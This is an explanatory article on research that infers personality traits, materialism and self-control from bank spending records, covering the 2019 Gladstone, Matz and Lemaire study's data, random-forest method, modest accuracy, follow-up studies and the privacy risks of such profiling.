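# Inferring Psychological Traits from Bank Spending Records: The Study by Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire

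## What the study asked, and the data it used

In 2019 Joe Gladstone, Sandra Matz and Alain Lemaire, researchers at business schools in London and New York, published *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?* in the journal *Psychological Science*. They wanted to know whether a computer model could estimate people's psychological traits from a year of their bank transactions alone. They matched two million spending records with questionnaires that 2,193 account holders had filled in. The correlation between the model's estimates and the questionnaire scores was weak for five broad personality traits, averaging 0.15. It was higher for materialism, at 0.33, but those estimates were still far from precise.

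A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. An r of 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step, 0 means there is no such relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. Here, the two numbers for each person are the model's estimate of a trait and the questionnaire score. An r of 0.15 means that people the model rated high on a trait tended to score higher on it, with a great many exceptions.

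Bank transactions are one kind of digital footprint, a record of behaviour that people leave by using digital services. Researchers had already predicted personality from Facebook profiles, Twitter accounts, Flickr pictures and music collections. Payments were an attractive next candidate because nearly everybody buys things, including people who don't post pictures. Gladstone and colleagues cite a count of more than 14 billion payment cards in circulation. In a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Your Spending Data May Reveal Aspects of Your Personality*, Gladstone called the result the first demonstration that researchers can predict personality from spending.

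Most of the earlier work dealt with the Big Five, the most widely accepted model of personality, which places people on five scales. Openness runs from conventional to keen on new experience, conscientiousness from careless to dependable, extraversion from reserved to outgoing, agreeableness from quarrelsome to warm, and neuroticism from calm to anxious and easily upset. Gladstone and colleagues studied these five traits and two narrower ones, materialism and self-control. Materialism is the importance a person gives to possessions and physical comfort, and self-control is the ability to regulate one's impulses. Earlier research had found that materialistic people prefer goods to experiences, and that people with more self-control buy less on impulse and save more. The researchers therefore expected spending to predict these two traits better than it predicted the Big Five.

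### Why payments might reflect personality

Everybody needs food and somewhere to live, and spending on those things may have little to do with character, but beyond these basic needs people can choose what to buy. Consumer researchers have argued at least since Levy's 1959 article "Symbols for Sale" that people buy things partly for what the things mean to them. Sirgy's self-congruity theory holds that people prefer products whose image fits their self-image. In research that Aaker published in 1997, people attached such images to products, associating the *Wall Street Journal* with competence and MTV with excitement.

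Much of the evidence for this came from laboratories, or from what people remembered buying or said they would buy. Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell used bank records instead in *Money Buys Happiness When Spending Fits Our Personality* (2016). In late 2014 a multinational bank emailed their survey to 150,000 of its UK customers. Only 1,013 people, fewer than 1%, completed it, and after exclusions the analysis covered 625 people and 76,863 transactions over six months. The researchers reduced the bank's 112 spending categories to 59. They then asked 100 online workers to imagine spending categories as people and rate them on the Big Five, from −3 to 3. The raters agreed closely. They rated books as introverted (−0.82 on extraversion) and pubs as extraverted (2.22), and gave gambling the lowest conscientiousness score (−2.08).

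With customers and categories both scored on the same five traits, Matz and colleagues could calculate how well each customer matched each category. They converted all scores to standard deviations above or below the average and took the ordinary geometric distance between the two:

match = average distance − √[(O of person − O of category)² + … + (N of person − N of category)²]

The letters stand for the traits, from openness to neuroticism, and a higher value means a better fit.

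People spent more in the categories that fitted their personalities. A customer at the 84th percentile of extraversion spent about £52 a year more on pub nights than one at the 16th percentile, and the same gap in conscientiousness went with an extra £124 a year on health and fitness. These are small sums for a large difference in personality. The estimated effect of a good match also fell from 0.09 to 0.03 when the researchers controlled for the separate effects of the customers' traits and the categories' traits, though it stayed statistically significant.

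The paper's title refers to a further finding, that customers whose purchases fitted their personality reported somewhat higher life satisfaction. In an experiment with 79 students, introverts were also happier with a £7 bookshop voucher than with one for a bar, while extraverts showed no preference. What matters for the later study is the spending result, which shows that personality and spending are related on average. It was still unclear whether anyone could infer a single customer's personality from their payments, since average differences of this size could easily be hidden by everything else that affects a household's budget.

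It was also unclear from theory how payments would compare with social media as a guide to psychological traits. Gladstone and colleagues used a distinction from a 2002 study of offices and bedrooms by Gosling, Ko, Mannarelli and Morris. The distinction is between identity claims, which are deliberate signals of who one is, such as Facebook Likes, and behavioural residue, which is the traces people unintentionally leave through what they do, such as payments.

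Residues might be the better evidence because the bank records payments automatically, including purchases that people hide from others, which leaves less room for posing. They might instead be worse because they reveal less about how people see themselves and want to be seen. Someone who Likes a page about philosophy is showing friends both, while a supermarket bill is a much weaker signal of either.

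The comparison somewhat favors identity claims, because the researchers judged accuracy against people's own questionnaire answers, which are also self-descriptions. If a man thinks of himself as disciplined but his bank statement suggests otherwise, a model that followed the bank statement would count as wrong. Some payments are also partly identity claims rather than pure residue. The researchers expected a link between spending and traits because people buy things to express themselves, and a necklace worn in public is closer to an identity claim than a mortgage payment is.

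### The app users and their records

The transactions came from a UK money management app that shows a user's accounts and cards from different banks in one place. In May 2017 the app's customers received an email with a link to the survey and the chance to win a tablet computer. In total, 2,193 people completed the survey and agreed to let the researchers match their answers with their transactions. The records covered twelve months and included two million transactions, or roughly 900 per person, about 75 a month.

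Pooling accounts was an improvement on the 2016 study, which had only current accounts from a single bank and so missed whatever a customer bought with another bank's credit card. The app recorded spending from both the current account and the credit card, provided the user had connected them. The data did not show what users bought with cash, only that they had withdrawn it.

The app supplied age and income for 1,875 of the participants. Their mean age was 38, with a standard deviation of about 11 years. The researchers inferred gender by running first names through a names database, which gave 43% male, 11% female and 46% unknown. About four in five of those classified were therefore men, but the gender balance of the other 46% is unknown.

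These people chose to use a budgeting app, then to answer an email, then to share their bank data with researchers, so they selected themselves at three stages. Gladstone and colleagues don't report how many customers received the email, so readers can't calculate a response rate to compare with the bank's. They don't name the app either. Sara Weston and David Condon, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology about a related study of holiday spending that Gladstone also worked on, explain that they withheld the name of their UK app to protect participants' privacy. The policy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the app's users with the population.

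Figures for similar services give some idea of the likely skew. In *Appendix B. Representativeness*, Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies compared users of one such app, Money Dashboard, with national survey samples. The users were slightly younger, with a larger share between 26 and 45. Open Banking's *Profile of Adopters*, which describes people in the UK who let apps read their bank data, reports that 68% were under 45 and 56% were male. These adopters were also less confident about money than the general population; 43% worried that they had too little saved, and 31% worried about their debts.

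A skewed sample can show that spending and personality are linked, but it is a poor guide to how strong the link is among other people. If users of a budgeting app handle money in similar ways, their self-control will vary less than the whole population's, which usually lowers the correlation. The sample could also overstate the link, because a model trained mostly on men in their thirties may pick up patterns that have no connection with personality among pensioners. The researchers tested their model on people left out of the training data, but those people used the same app, so the test could not reveal either problem.

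### Fourteen questions

The questionnaires are the weakest part of the data. All seven traits together rested on fourteen questions.

Ten of these made up the BFI-10, a shortened Big Five questionnaire with two questions for each trait. People rate how well each description fits them on a five-point scale. *Psychological factors and consumer behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study that used the same form, gives "outgoing, sociable" as an example for extraversion and "does a thorough job" as one for conscientiousness. Three more questions measured materialism: whether people admire owners of expensive homes, cars and clothes, whether they like a lot of luxury, and whether they would be happier if they could afford to buy more. One statement, "I am good at resisting temptation", measured self-control.

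The trouble with so few questions is low reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait itself and not from chance, such as an ambiguous word or a careless click. Psychologists often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of questions and with how strongly the answers to them correlate. For two questions the standard formula is short:

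α = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between the two answers. The two agreeableness answers correlated at only 0.20, which gives an alpha of 0.33. The two extraversion answers correlated at 0.59, which gives about 0.74 (Gladstone and colleagues report 0.75). The other three Big Five traits fell between these. Materialism reached 0.62. Self-control has no alpha at all, because a single question has no partner to correlate with.

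Noise of this kind limits how accurate any model can appear. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.33, even perfect estimates of people's true agreeableness would correlate with their scores at only about 0.57, the square root of 0.33. The ceiling for extraversion is about 0.87. This is why Gladstone and colleagues also report accuracies corrected for measurement error.

Alpha probably understates the reliability of the BFI-10, though, because the two questions for each trait deliberately cover different sides of it, so the answers need not agree closely. *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education* makes this point in defence of the questionnaire and cites a much higher figure, 0.75 on average, for the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. *Who feels like they belong?*, a study of college students, found lower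 agreement between two occasions, from 0.53 to 0.69. Its alphas in the first round were similar to those in the spending study, at 0.69 for extraversion and 0.32 for agreeableness. The spending study's low alphas are therefore typical of the questionnaire and need not mean that the app's users answered carelessly. They do make the corrected accuracies less certain, because a correction that uses too low a reliability raises the accuracy too much.

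Gladstone and colleagues write that the way they collected the data forced them to limit the survey to a bare minimum of questions. They concede that using one question to measure self-control is not ideal and defend it as a pragmatic approximation. A longer questionnaire would have measured each person better, but presumably fewer of the app's customers would have finished it, and a prediction model needs data from many people.

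The materialism questions have a different weakness, which more questions of the same sort would not fix. They ask about luxury and buying things, which is very close to the behaviour in the bank records, so materialism should be easier to predict than a trait as general as agreeableness. The last of the three questions is also ambiguous, because someone short of money may well agree that being able to afford more would make them happier without caring about possessions more than other people do.

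## How spending records were turned into predictions

A prediction model needs the same kinds of numbers for every person, and bank records don't come in that form. One customer might make 400 payments in a year and another 2,000, at different shops on different days. Gladstone and colleagues therefore first reduced each customer's year to 313 features. A feature is one number that describes a person, such as the share of their spending that goes on books. Of the 313, 279 were for categories of spending and 34 for types of merchant.

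### Shares of spending

The company behind the app had automatically sorted purchases into 279 categories, such as supermarkets, furniture stores and insurance policies. The researchers added up what each customer spent in each category over the year before the survey, then divided each sum by that customer's total spending. Someone who spent £500 out of £30,000 on books has a share of about 1.7%, as does someone who spent £50 out of £3,000.

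Measured in pounds, these two people's spending would look very different, mainly because one has more money. Richer people spend more on almost everything, so a model built on amounts in pounds might largely be estimating income. Shares of spending better reflect how people choose to use the money they have.

Shares of spending don't entirely remove the effect of wealth, as the researchers acknowledge, because rich and poor households divide their budgets differently. *ONS updates on Household Income and Expenditure* (Colvin and Swinn, 2026) gives figures from the UK's Office for National Statistics for the year to March 2025. The poorest fifth of households put 15.2% of their spending into food and soft drinks, against 11% for all households, and 25.7% into housing, fuel and power, against 18%. According to the ONS, the poorest fifth spent £10.10 a week on package holidays abroad and the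 richest fifth £61.20, or about 2.5% and 5.6% of their total spending. A high share for travel therefore reflects income as well as taste.

Shares also depend on one another, because they have to add up to 100%. Suppose two people each spend £1,500 a year in pubs and £16,500 on other things, but the second also pays £12,000 towards a mortgage. The same pub spending is then 8.3% of the first person's total and 5% of the second's.

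### From 658 merchants to 34 topics

Many transactions also carried the name of a merchant. The data contained 658 identifiable merchants, and the remaining transactions were labeled "no merchant tag". If the researchers had added a feature for each merchant, nearly all the entries would have been zero, because most people never shop at most merchants. With only about 2,000 customers, a model would have had very little evidence about any one merchant.

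They used latent Dirichlet allocation instead, a statistical method best known from text analysis that groups items that tend to occur together into "topics". Hornsby, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptual Organization is Revealed by Consumer Activity Patterns*, applied it to 1.25 million baskets from a British supermarket chain and got 25 topics. One consisted largely of egg noodles, beansprouts and stir-fry vegetables, although the method had no information about recipes. Topics built only from purchases can also make sense to people who know the trade. When 51 retail experts had to pick a label for a topic from four options, they chose the researchers' own label 92.8% of the time.

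The spending study treated a customer's whole year of spending as one basket. Someone who bought twice from Amazon and once from Apple had an unordered "bag of tags" containing Amazon twice and Apple once. One topic contained McDonald's, KFC, Pizza Hut, Subway and Burger King, and another contained Costa, Starbucks and Caffe Nero. Gladstone and colleagues labelled these "Fast Food" and "Coffee Shops". Other topics covered utilities, electronics and investment services.

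The method treats each customer as a mixture of topics, for instance 80% fast food and 20% coffee shops. The mixture gives the chance that any one of the customer's purchases is from a particular merchant:

chance of merchant = sum over topics of (customer's weight on the topic × merchant's chance within the topic)

If McDonald's makes up 40% of the fast-food topic and Costa makes up 50% of the coffee topic (invented figures), this customer's purchases should be 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% McDonald's and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% Costa. In practice the computer works backwards from the bags, searching for the topics and weights that make those bags most probable.

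The researchers had to choose the number of topics. Too few would put burgers and coffee in the same topic, while too many would start to describe the quirks of individual customers. They built topics on 80% of the data and checked them on the other 20% using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely merchants left to choose from when the model predicts a merchant. They chose 34 topics based on this test, in which a lower score is better.

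The topics add information that the category shares lack. A bag of tags counts purchases rather than pounds spent, so a £3 coffee counts as much as a £900 laptop. But it can be hard to tell from a merchant's name what someone bought. The most common names in the data were Tesco (5.68%), Amazon (4.01%), Sainsbury's (3.80%) and PayPal (3.36%). The first three sell a wide range of goods, and PayPal only processes the payment.

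### One tree, then many

To get from 313 features to a trait score, the researchers used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A very small one for extraversion, with invented numbers, might look like this:

- Does dining and drinking take more than 6% of spending?
  - If yes: do flights take more than 2%? Yes gives 3.9, no gives 3.5.
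  - If no: is the weight on the coffee-shop topic above 20%? Yes gives 3.2, no gives 2.8.

Anna, an invented customer, spends £25,000 a year, including £2,000 on dining and drinking and £250 on flights. Dining and drinking make up 8% of her spending, which puts her on the tree's first branch. Flights make up 1%, which then leads to a predicted extraversion score of 3.5 on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 5. This is the average score of the people in the training data whose spending put them on the same two branches.

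At each branching point, the computer chooses a question by trying out pairs of features and cut-offs and keeping the pair that makes the scores within each of the two resulting groups as similar as possible. It then does the same inside each group. A feature can therefore matter for some people and not for others. In Anna's tree, for example, flights affect the prediction only for people who spend a lot on eating and drinking out.

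The trouble with a single tree is that the groups shrink quickly. After a few questions, three outgoing people who happen to have bought garden furniture can produce a branch about garden furniture. A different sample of customers would have produced a different tree. Averaging many trees cancels much of this luck, provided that the trees don't all make the same mistakes. The standard formula is

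variance of the forest's error = c·v + (1 − c)·v / B

where v is the variance of a single tree's error due to the luck of the sample, c is the correlation between the errors of any two trees, and B is the number of trees. If c is 0.3, a forest of 50 trees cuts the variance to 31% of v, and 350 trees only get it down to 30%. Bringing c down to 0.1 does far more, since 50 trees then cut it to 12%.

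Randomness helps keep the trees from all making similar mistakes. Each tree gets a random sample of people, drawn with replacement, so some people appear more than once and about a third are left out. At each branching point, the computer can also choose from only a random subset of the features. Without that restriction, if dining and drinking were the best single clue to extraversion, almost every tree would begin with it, and the trees' errors would be similar.

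Gladstone and colleagues compare the random forest to asking hundreds of therapists for a diagnosis instead of trusting one. The comparison is good but limited, because therapists who all trained on the same unusual patients would make the same mistakes. Similarly, averaging the trees' predictions can't remove errors from the questionnaire or from studying only users of a budgeting app.

A forest is also much harder to interpret than a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and it may be only slightly more accurate. *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on the spending of 6,408 users of an American savings app. Linear models had an average AUC of 58.1% and random forests 59.3%. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a person who has the trait above one who does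 not, and guessing gives 50%.

### Tuning and testing

Gladstone and colleagues tried 105 combinations of random forest settings (7 × 5 × 3). They varied the number of trees (from 50 to 350 in steps of 50), the maximum depth of each tree (5, 15, 30, 60 or 120 questions), and the size of the random subset of features. The subset size was the logarithm of the total number of features, its square root (about 18 out of 313), or the full total, which removes that source of randomness.

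The depth limit shows why testing needs care. A tree five questions deep has at most 32 endpoints, so each one averages over dozens of people. A tree fifteen questions deep can have up to 32,768, far more than there were customers. It can overfit by splitting until nearly every endpoint holds one person, which lets it reproduce the training scores almost perfectly, including errors from careless clicks.

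The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the 2,193 people at random into ten groups of about 219 and set one group aside. They used two thirds of the remaining 1,974 or so (about 1,300 people) to fit the forests, and the other third (about 650) to find which of the 105 settings predicted best. They then used the best model to predict the traits of the 219 people they had set aside, and correlated those predictions with the questionnaire scores. They did this ten times, setting aside a different group each time, so that everyone was in the test group once. A single round would have given an imprecise result, because with 219 people chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.07.

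Scoring the model on the people used to fit it would not have shown how well it predicts traits in new people. Ramon and colleagues describe the extreme case, a table that only lists which individuals belong in a class. It works very well for the people it contains but can never pick out anyone new, because a new person's identifier isn't in the table.

Scoring it on the 650 people used to choose the settings would have been a subtler mistake. If spending had nothing to do with personality, a model tested on a group that size would still typically show a correlation of about 0.04, positive or negative, by chance. The best of 105 such models would show about 0.10. The real inflation would be smaller, since forests with similar settings make similar predictions, but even part of 0.10 matters when the average result for the Big Five was 0.15.

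The training and test data may not have been completely separate. The researchers appear to have built the 34 merchant topics once, before dividing people into ten groups, so the test customers' purchases could have helped shape the topics. This probably made little difference, because the topics don't use questionnaire answers.

### Which categories went with which traits

Nobody can read hundreds of trees and say what they add up to. To give readers some idea of what drove the predictions, Gladstone and colleagues calculated the plain correlation between each spending category and each trait. They highlight these links:

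| Trait | People who score higher spend a larger share on | and a smaller share on |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | flights | |
| Conscientiousness | savings | |
| Extraversion | dining and drinking | |
| Agreeableness | donations | |
| Neuroticism | | mortgage payments |
| Materialism | jewellery | donations |
| Self-control | | bank charges |

Most of these are unsurprising. They also fit the ratings Matz and colleagues collected for their 2016 study. Online workers gave charities the highest agreeableness score of all 59 categories (2.31) and foreign travel one of the highest openness scores (2.54).

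The article names the links without giving their sizes, and the way the researchers selected them is a reason for some caution. Comparing 279 categories with seven traits produces 1,953 correlations, and about 100 of these would pass the usual 5% test of significance by chance alone. The researchers' supplement lists the categories with the five most positive and five most negative correlations for each trait. Even if a trait had no connection with spending, the highest of 279 correlations in a sample this large would be around 0.06. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the links with savings, travel and charity, since earlier research had found the same patterns, but it is harder to rule out for a link that nobody had predicted.

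A real correlation may also have little to do with temperament. Anxious people, for example, may spend less on mortgages because they earn less or rent. In the Chartered Institute of Housing's table *Households by tenure and income group in the United Kingdom, 2023/24*, 6% of households in the lowest tenth by income were buying with a mortgage, compared with 67% in the highest. Mortgage spending is also zero for the third of households that have paid off their homes, though their circumstances are very different from a tenant's.

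These correlations also don't show how the model reached its predictions. Ramon and colleagues point out that a correlation calculated before building a model need not reflect what the model learns from the data. Each correlation covers only one spending category, while a tree combines several. Gladstone and colleagues give the hypothetical example that buying jewellery might indicate materialism in women but agreeableness in men, who more often buy it for someone else. If a model also included gender, the same purchase could raise a woman's predicted materialism but a man's predicted agreeableness. Features also overlap, so a forest may get the same information from the fast-food topic as from a takeaway category, and hardly use one of them.

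Some of the most striking correlations apply to very few people. Ramon and colleagues describe an earlier study of Facebook Likes in which liking a page called "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. The average user had liked only 170 of the 55,814 pages in that model, so the page played no part in identifying most of the people it rated as intelligent. The same could be true of jewellery. Many customers probably bought none all year, and the model still had to estimate their materialism from their other spending.

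## How accurate the predictions were

The model predicted materialism best, with a correlation of 0.33 between its estimates and the questionnaire scores, and openness worst, with 0.12. The average for all seven traits was 0.19. As Gladstone and colleagues had expected, the model predicted the two narrower traits, materialism and self-control, more accurately than the Big Five. They report an average of 0.15 for the Big Five and 0.30 for the narrower traits, which puts self-control at about 0.27.

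There are two common ways to translate such numbers. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The other is the chance that a person's estimate and score fall on the same side of the median, so that the model correctly places the person in the upper or lower half. If both sets of numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that chance is

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

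with the arcsine in radians.

| | r | Variation explained | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| Self-control | 0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Big Five average | 0.15 | 2% | 55% |
| Openness | 0.12 | 1% | 54% |

Random guessing would place 50 out of 100 customers in the correct half (high or low) for a given trait. The model places 61 correctly for materialism and 55 for a typical Big Five trait.

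The model does little to narrow down a single person's score. Its typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from giving everyone the average score. That ratio is 94% for materialism and 99% for a Big Five trait with an r of 0.15, so using a year of someone's payments to estimate how extraverted or agreeable they are reduces the typical error by about 1%.

Weak correlations are more useful for picking out groups than for judging individuals. If someone selected the 10% of customers with the highest predicted materialism, then on the same bell-curve assumption, about 73% of them would score above the median on the questionnaire and 27% below it. The group's average would be 0.58 standard deviations above the average for all customers. For a trait with an r of 0.15, 60% of the selected group would score above the median, and the group's average would be 0.26 standard deviations above the overall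 average.

### Correcting for a noisy questionnaire

Some of the model's apparent errors are really errors in the questionnaire. Suppose each score is the sum of a person's true trait and random noise unrelated to their spending. The model can't predict the noise, so the noise does nothing to make estimates and scores rise and fall together. It does spread the scores out, and the formula for a correlation divides by that spread, which makes r smaller. Since the trait accounts for a share α of the variation in scores (the reliability), its own standard deviation is √α times that of the scores. Dividing by √α therefore undoes the damage:

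ρ = r / √α

The correction for attenuation divides a correlation by the square root of the trait measure's reliability. For materialism, which had a reliability of 0.62, this gives 0.33 / √0.62 = 0.42. The average correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.21 for the Big Five and from 0.19 to 0.24 for all seven traits.

Correcting for measurement error doesn't improve the model's predictions. A company that bought them and checked them against the same questionnaire would still find a correlation of 0.33 for materialism. The corrected figure of 0.42 is an estimate of what the correlation would be if materialism could be measured perfectly. It is useful for judging how strongly materialism and spending are linked, and for comparing studies whose questionnaires differ in quality. Even if that estimate is right, the model would place only 64% of people in the correct half for materialism.

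The estimate also depends on the reliability used, which is probably too low for the Big Five. If the true reliability were 0.75 for all five traits, the corrected average would be 0.17 instead of 0.21.

### What age, gender and one month of payments can do

To test whether a year of bank records predicts traits better than a few basic facts about a person, Gladstone and colleagues built a second model that used only age and gender. Its correlations averaged 0.11 across the seven traits, compared with 0.19 for the spending model, and it did better than the spending model only for agreeableness.

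This baseline was easy to beat. The researchers lacked gender for nearly half the participants and age for about one in seven, and complete data would probably have raised the baseline's accuracy above 0.11. They also left out income, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the spending model's accuracy comes from identifying who is well off.

A third model used spending, age and gender together and reached 0.20, barely more than the 0.19 for spending alone. If spending carried entirely separate information from age and gender, the combined figure would have been about √(0.19² + 0.11²) = 0.22. Some of the information therefore seems to overlap, presumably because payments reveal something about a person's age and gender. Adding a year of spending data to age and gender raised the variation explained from roughly 1% to 4%.

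The researchers also tested how the amount of spending data affected accuracy, using between one and eleven months of payments to estimate the traits of people left out of the training data. One month gave an average correlation of 0.15 across all seven traits, and six months gave 0.19, the same as the full year. Many payments, such as groceries, bills and commuting, are much the same from month to month. A longer history would therefore probably not improve the predictions much, though more participants or a longer questionnaire might.

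### Richer and poorer customers

A model that is reasonably accurate on average can still work badly for some groups. Its predictions might be worse for poorer customers, because people who spend nearly everything on necessities have fewer chances to show their tastes. Gladstone and colleagues averaged each person's prediction errors across the seven traits, ignoring whether the estimates were too high or too low. They then tested whether this average error varied with age, salary, total spending or neighbourhood deprivation, which they took from census data for the person's postal area.

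The four variables together explained 0.4% of the variation in error. Only deprivation was statistically significant (β = 0.058, p = 0.028). An increase of one standard deviation in deprivation was associated with errors 0.058 standard deviations larger. Greater deprivation was associated with larger errors for every trait, but when each trait was tested separately, the association was significant only for neuroticism and self-control. The researchers call the effect small and weak and want to see it replicated. Their caution is reasonable, because testing four variables at the 5% level gives a nearly 19% chance of at least one false positive.

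The predictions were less accurate for people living in deprived areas. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire suggest that these people may have less money to spend on what suits them. But neither a person's salary nor their total spending made a significant difference to accuracy, so the researchers also suggest that deprived areas may offer fewer places to spend money in ways that reflect personality.

The researchers conclude that accuracy was relatively stable across these groups, but this test could easily have missed a large difference. When a model explains so little, a person's error depends almost entirely on how far their score is from the average, and very little on how well the model works for them. If the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.19 in one group and not at all in another, but the groups were otherwise alike, errors in the second would be only about 4% larger. The test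 could also suggest a difference in accuracy where there is none, since people in deprived areas could show larger errors just because their neuroticism scores vary more. Calculating r separately for richer and poorer customers would have been a more direct test.

### Payments compared with Likes, music and pictures

Gladstone and colleagues compared their results with those of four earlier studies of the Big Five, using correlations corrected for attenuation. Facebook Likes and status updates predicted personality considerably better than spending did. Music preferences and pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, did about as well as spending.

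Spending predicted personality much less accurately than Facebook Likes or friends' ratings did. In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported an average correlation of 0.56 between predictions from Likes and people's own questionnaire answers, and 0.49 for ratings by the participants' Facebook friends. The average for spending was 0.15, or 0.21 after correction.

Gladstone and colleagues think the difference may arise because Likes are identity claims, while payments are mostly behavioural residue. They add a more practical reason, which is that a social media profile represents one person, but people also use a bank account to pay for the gas bill, the children's shoes and a partner's birthday present, which need not reflect the account holder's tastes.

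Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't test them because the studies differ in too many other ways. The researchers list sample size and make-up, measurement error and culture. Sample size alone could matter a great deal. Youyou and colleagues had 86,220 volunteers who each answered 100 questions, while the spending study had 2,193 people and ten questions on the Big Five. The correction for attenuation only partly makes up for this, because it adjusts for noise in the scores used to test a model but not for how much less a model learns from fewer people with noisier scores.

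The other two studies don't fit the distinction neatly either. The Flickr study used pictures that people had marked as favourites, which is a lot like Liking a page, yet its predictions were no better than those from payments. The music study, which Gladstone and colleagues class as a study of residue, drew part of its evidence from Facebook Likes. The researchers say a proper test would collect several kinds of footprint, such as Likes and payments, from the same people. That would remove most of these problems.

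Another possible source is what people say about themselves in conversation, which language models can read without special training. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations*, gave three such models transcripts of interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' ratings with the speakers' answers to the BFI-10, the same ten questions used in the spending study. The best correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. These correlations are similar to the spending results, but all three models are well over a year old, and none had learned from other people's questionnaire scores as the random forest had. The result is therefore a poor guide to what current models could do with the same interviews.

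### Later studies of spending

Gladstone and Matz worked with other colleagues on another study, *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns* (Tovanich, Centellegher et al., 2021). It used the records of 1,306 bank customers and added features that the first study lacked. Some described timing, such as whether purchases came in bursts. Others described how widely customers spread their money across categories and how much those categories changed over time.

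The ranking was similar, with materialism and self-control again the easiest to predict. Among the Big Five, only extraversion and neuroticism reached what the researchers considered a reasonable level of accuracy. They describe the task as challenging even with the larger set of features, which suggests that ignoring timing was not the only reason the first model's 2019 results were low. The study is weaker evidence that the ranking is real, because it shares two researchers and all seven traits with the first study, and the two samples may overlap.

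Ramon and colleagues, again including Matz, provide a better check because their participants used a different app in a different country. Their questionnaire was also better, with six questions for each Big Five trait and reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.85. They didn't measure materialism or self-control, so their study can't confirm the most successful part of the 2019 results.

The researchers used models to identify the people in the top or bottom third on each trait, and on 15 narrower aspects of the traits, such as anxiety and productivity. The AUC ranged from 53% to 64%, with an average of 59%. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 59% for identifying the top third corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.2, and the full AUC range corresponds to correlations from roughly 0.07 to 0.31.

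Ramon and colleagues' average looks like an improvement on 0.15, but the questionnaire may account for most of the difference. The corrected figure from 2019 was 0.21. On a questionnaire with a reliability of about 0.8, a link of that strength would show up as 0.21 × √0.8 = 0.19, close to what Ramon and colleagues found. The match is only rough because their average includes the narrower aspects, which had just two questions each, and their models used 578 features. Still, the two samples, from different countries, suggest a similarly weak link between spending and the Big Five.

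The studies agree less on which traits are easiest to predict. In the American data, conscientiousness and neuroticism were the easiest, and openness and agreeableness the hardest. Openness was also the hardest trait to predict in the 2019 study. Ramon and colleagues suggest that payments reveal more about how people manage themselves than about how they deal with others. That would explain why conscientiousness was easier to predict, but it explains the result for openness less well, since curiosity and a taste for art aren't particularly social.

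The American study also offers some evidence on whether such models work for people with little money. Ramon and colleagues describe their users as generally on low incomes, spending about $15,000 a year on average. If so, spending records still helped predict traits among people on tight budgets. However, the study's summary statistics put average yearly transactions at $47,236, perhaps because that figure includes transfers between accounts, so it is hard to tell how poor these users were.

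To understand how the models made their predictions, the researchers looked for simple rules that gave similar results. One rule for high neuroticism required a low share of spending on loans and mortgages, which is consistent with the link to mortgage payments in the British data. The feature that appeared in the rules for all five traits was Square Cash, an American app for sending money to friends and family. A British model could not use it, and Ramon and colleagues warn that it might stop being informative even in America if the app became more widely used, so an accuracy measured in 2019 may not last.

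For each person labelled highly neurotic, they also searched for a set of features that would reverse the label if set to the median. One woman's label depended on petrol stations, Square Cash and taxis. Another's depended on her average payment, clothing, fast food and public transport. Of these explanations, 91.1% were unique to one person, partly because 578 features can form more than 166,000 pairs. But most explanations also had no features in common, so there was no typical "neurotic" way of spending behind the label.

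A difference in a couple of spending habits could also be enough to change a person's label. On average, reversing a correct label took changes to 2.09 features, only slightly more than the 1.79 needed to reverse a wrong one.

Gowda and Ramachandra (2025) report a far higher figure, an accuracy of 99.03%, in *Humans’ psychological traits classification from their spending categories using artificial intelligence algorithms*. They had no questionnaire scores and assigned the trait labels from spending patterns, so their model mostly recovered their own labelling rule, and the figure can't be compared with the others.

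## What the study implies for the use of financial data

Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire end their article by warning that firms could use personality predictions to find vulnerable people, such as those low in self-control, and target them with persuasive advertising for things that harm them, such as gambling and smoking. A firm could also use a profile made from payments to decide who gets a letter, so people would find it hard to escape the profile by avoiding any one website or shop. The researchers say policymakers urgently need to protect people from such abuse.

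In Britain, gambling is the more realistic of the two examples, because the Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act 2002 bans nearly all tobacco advertising. But a gambling company with access to payment data could identify gamblers from their payments to bookmakers, so it would hardly need a psychological model. Estimates of self-control would be more useful for finding likely gamblers among people who have never paid a bookmaker.

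Two years later, Tovanich and colleagues, who included Gladstone and Matz, suggested that similar estimates of materialism, self-control, extraversion and neuroticism could improve budgeting apps, credit scoring and advertising for specific products. The advertising they recommend uses the same technique as the advertising in the 2019 warning. Whether it does harm depends on the product and who receives the message.

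Budgeting apps are the easiest of these uses to defend, because people can ignore advice that doesn't suit them, and credit scoring is the hardest. A trait estimate made from someone's payments adds no information about them beyond what the payments contain. A lender that has the payments and knows which past borrowers repaid can predict repayment directly. Estimating self-control first could help only if the lender had few repayment records to learn from. An applicant can also dispute a missed payment more easily than an estimate of their character.

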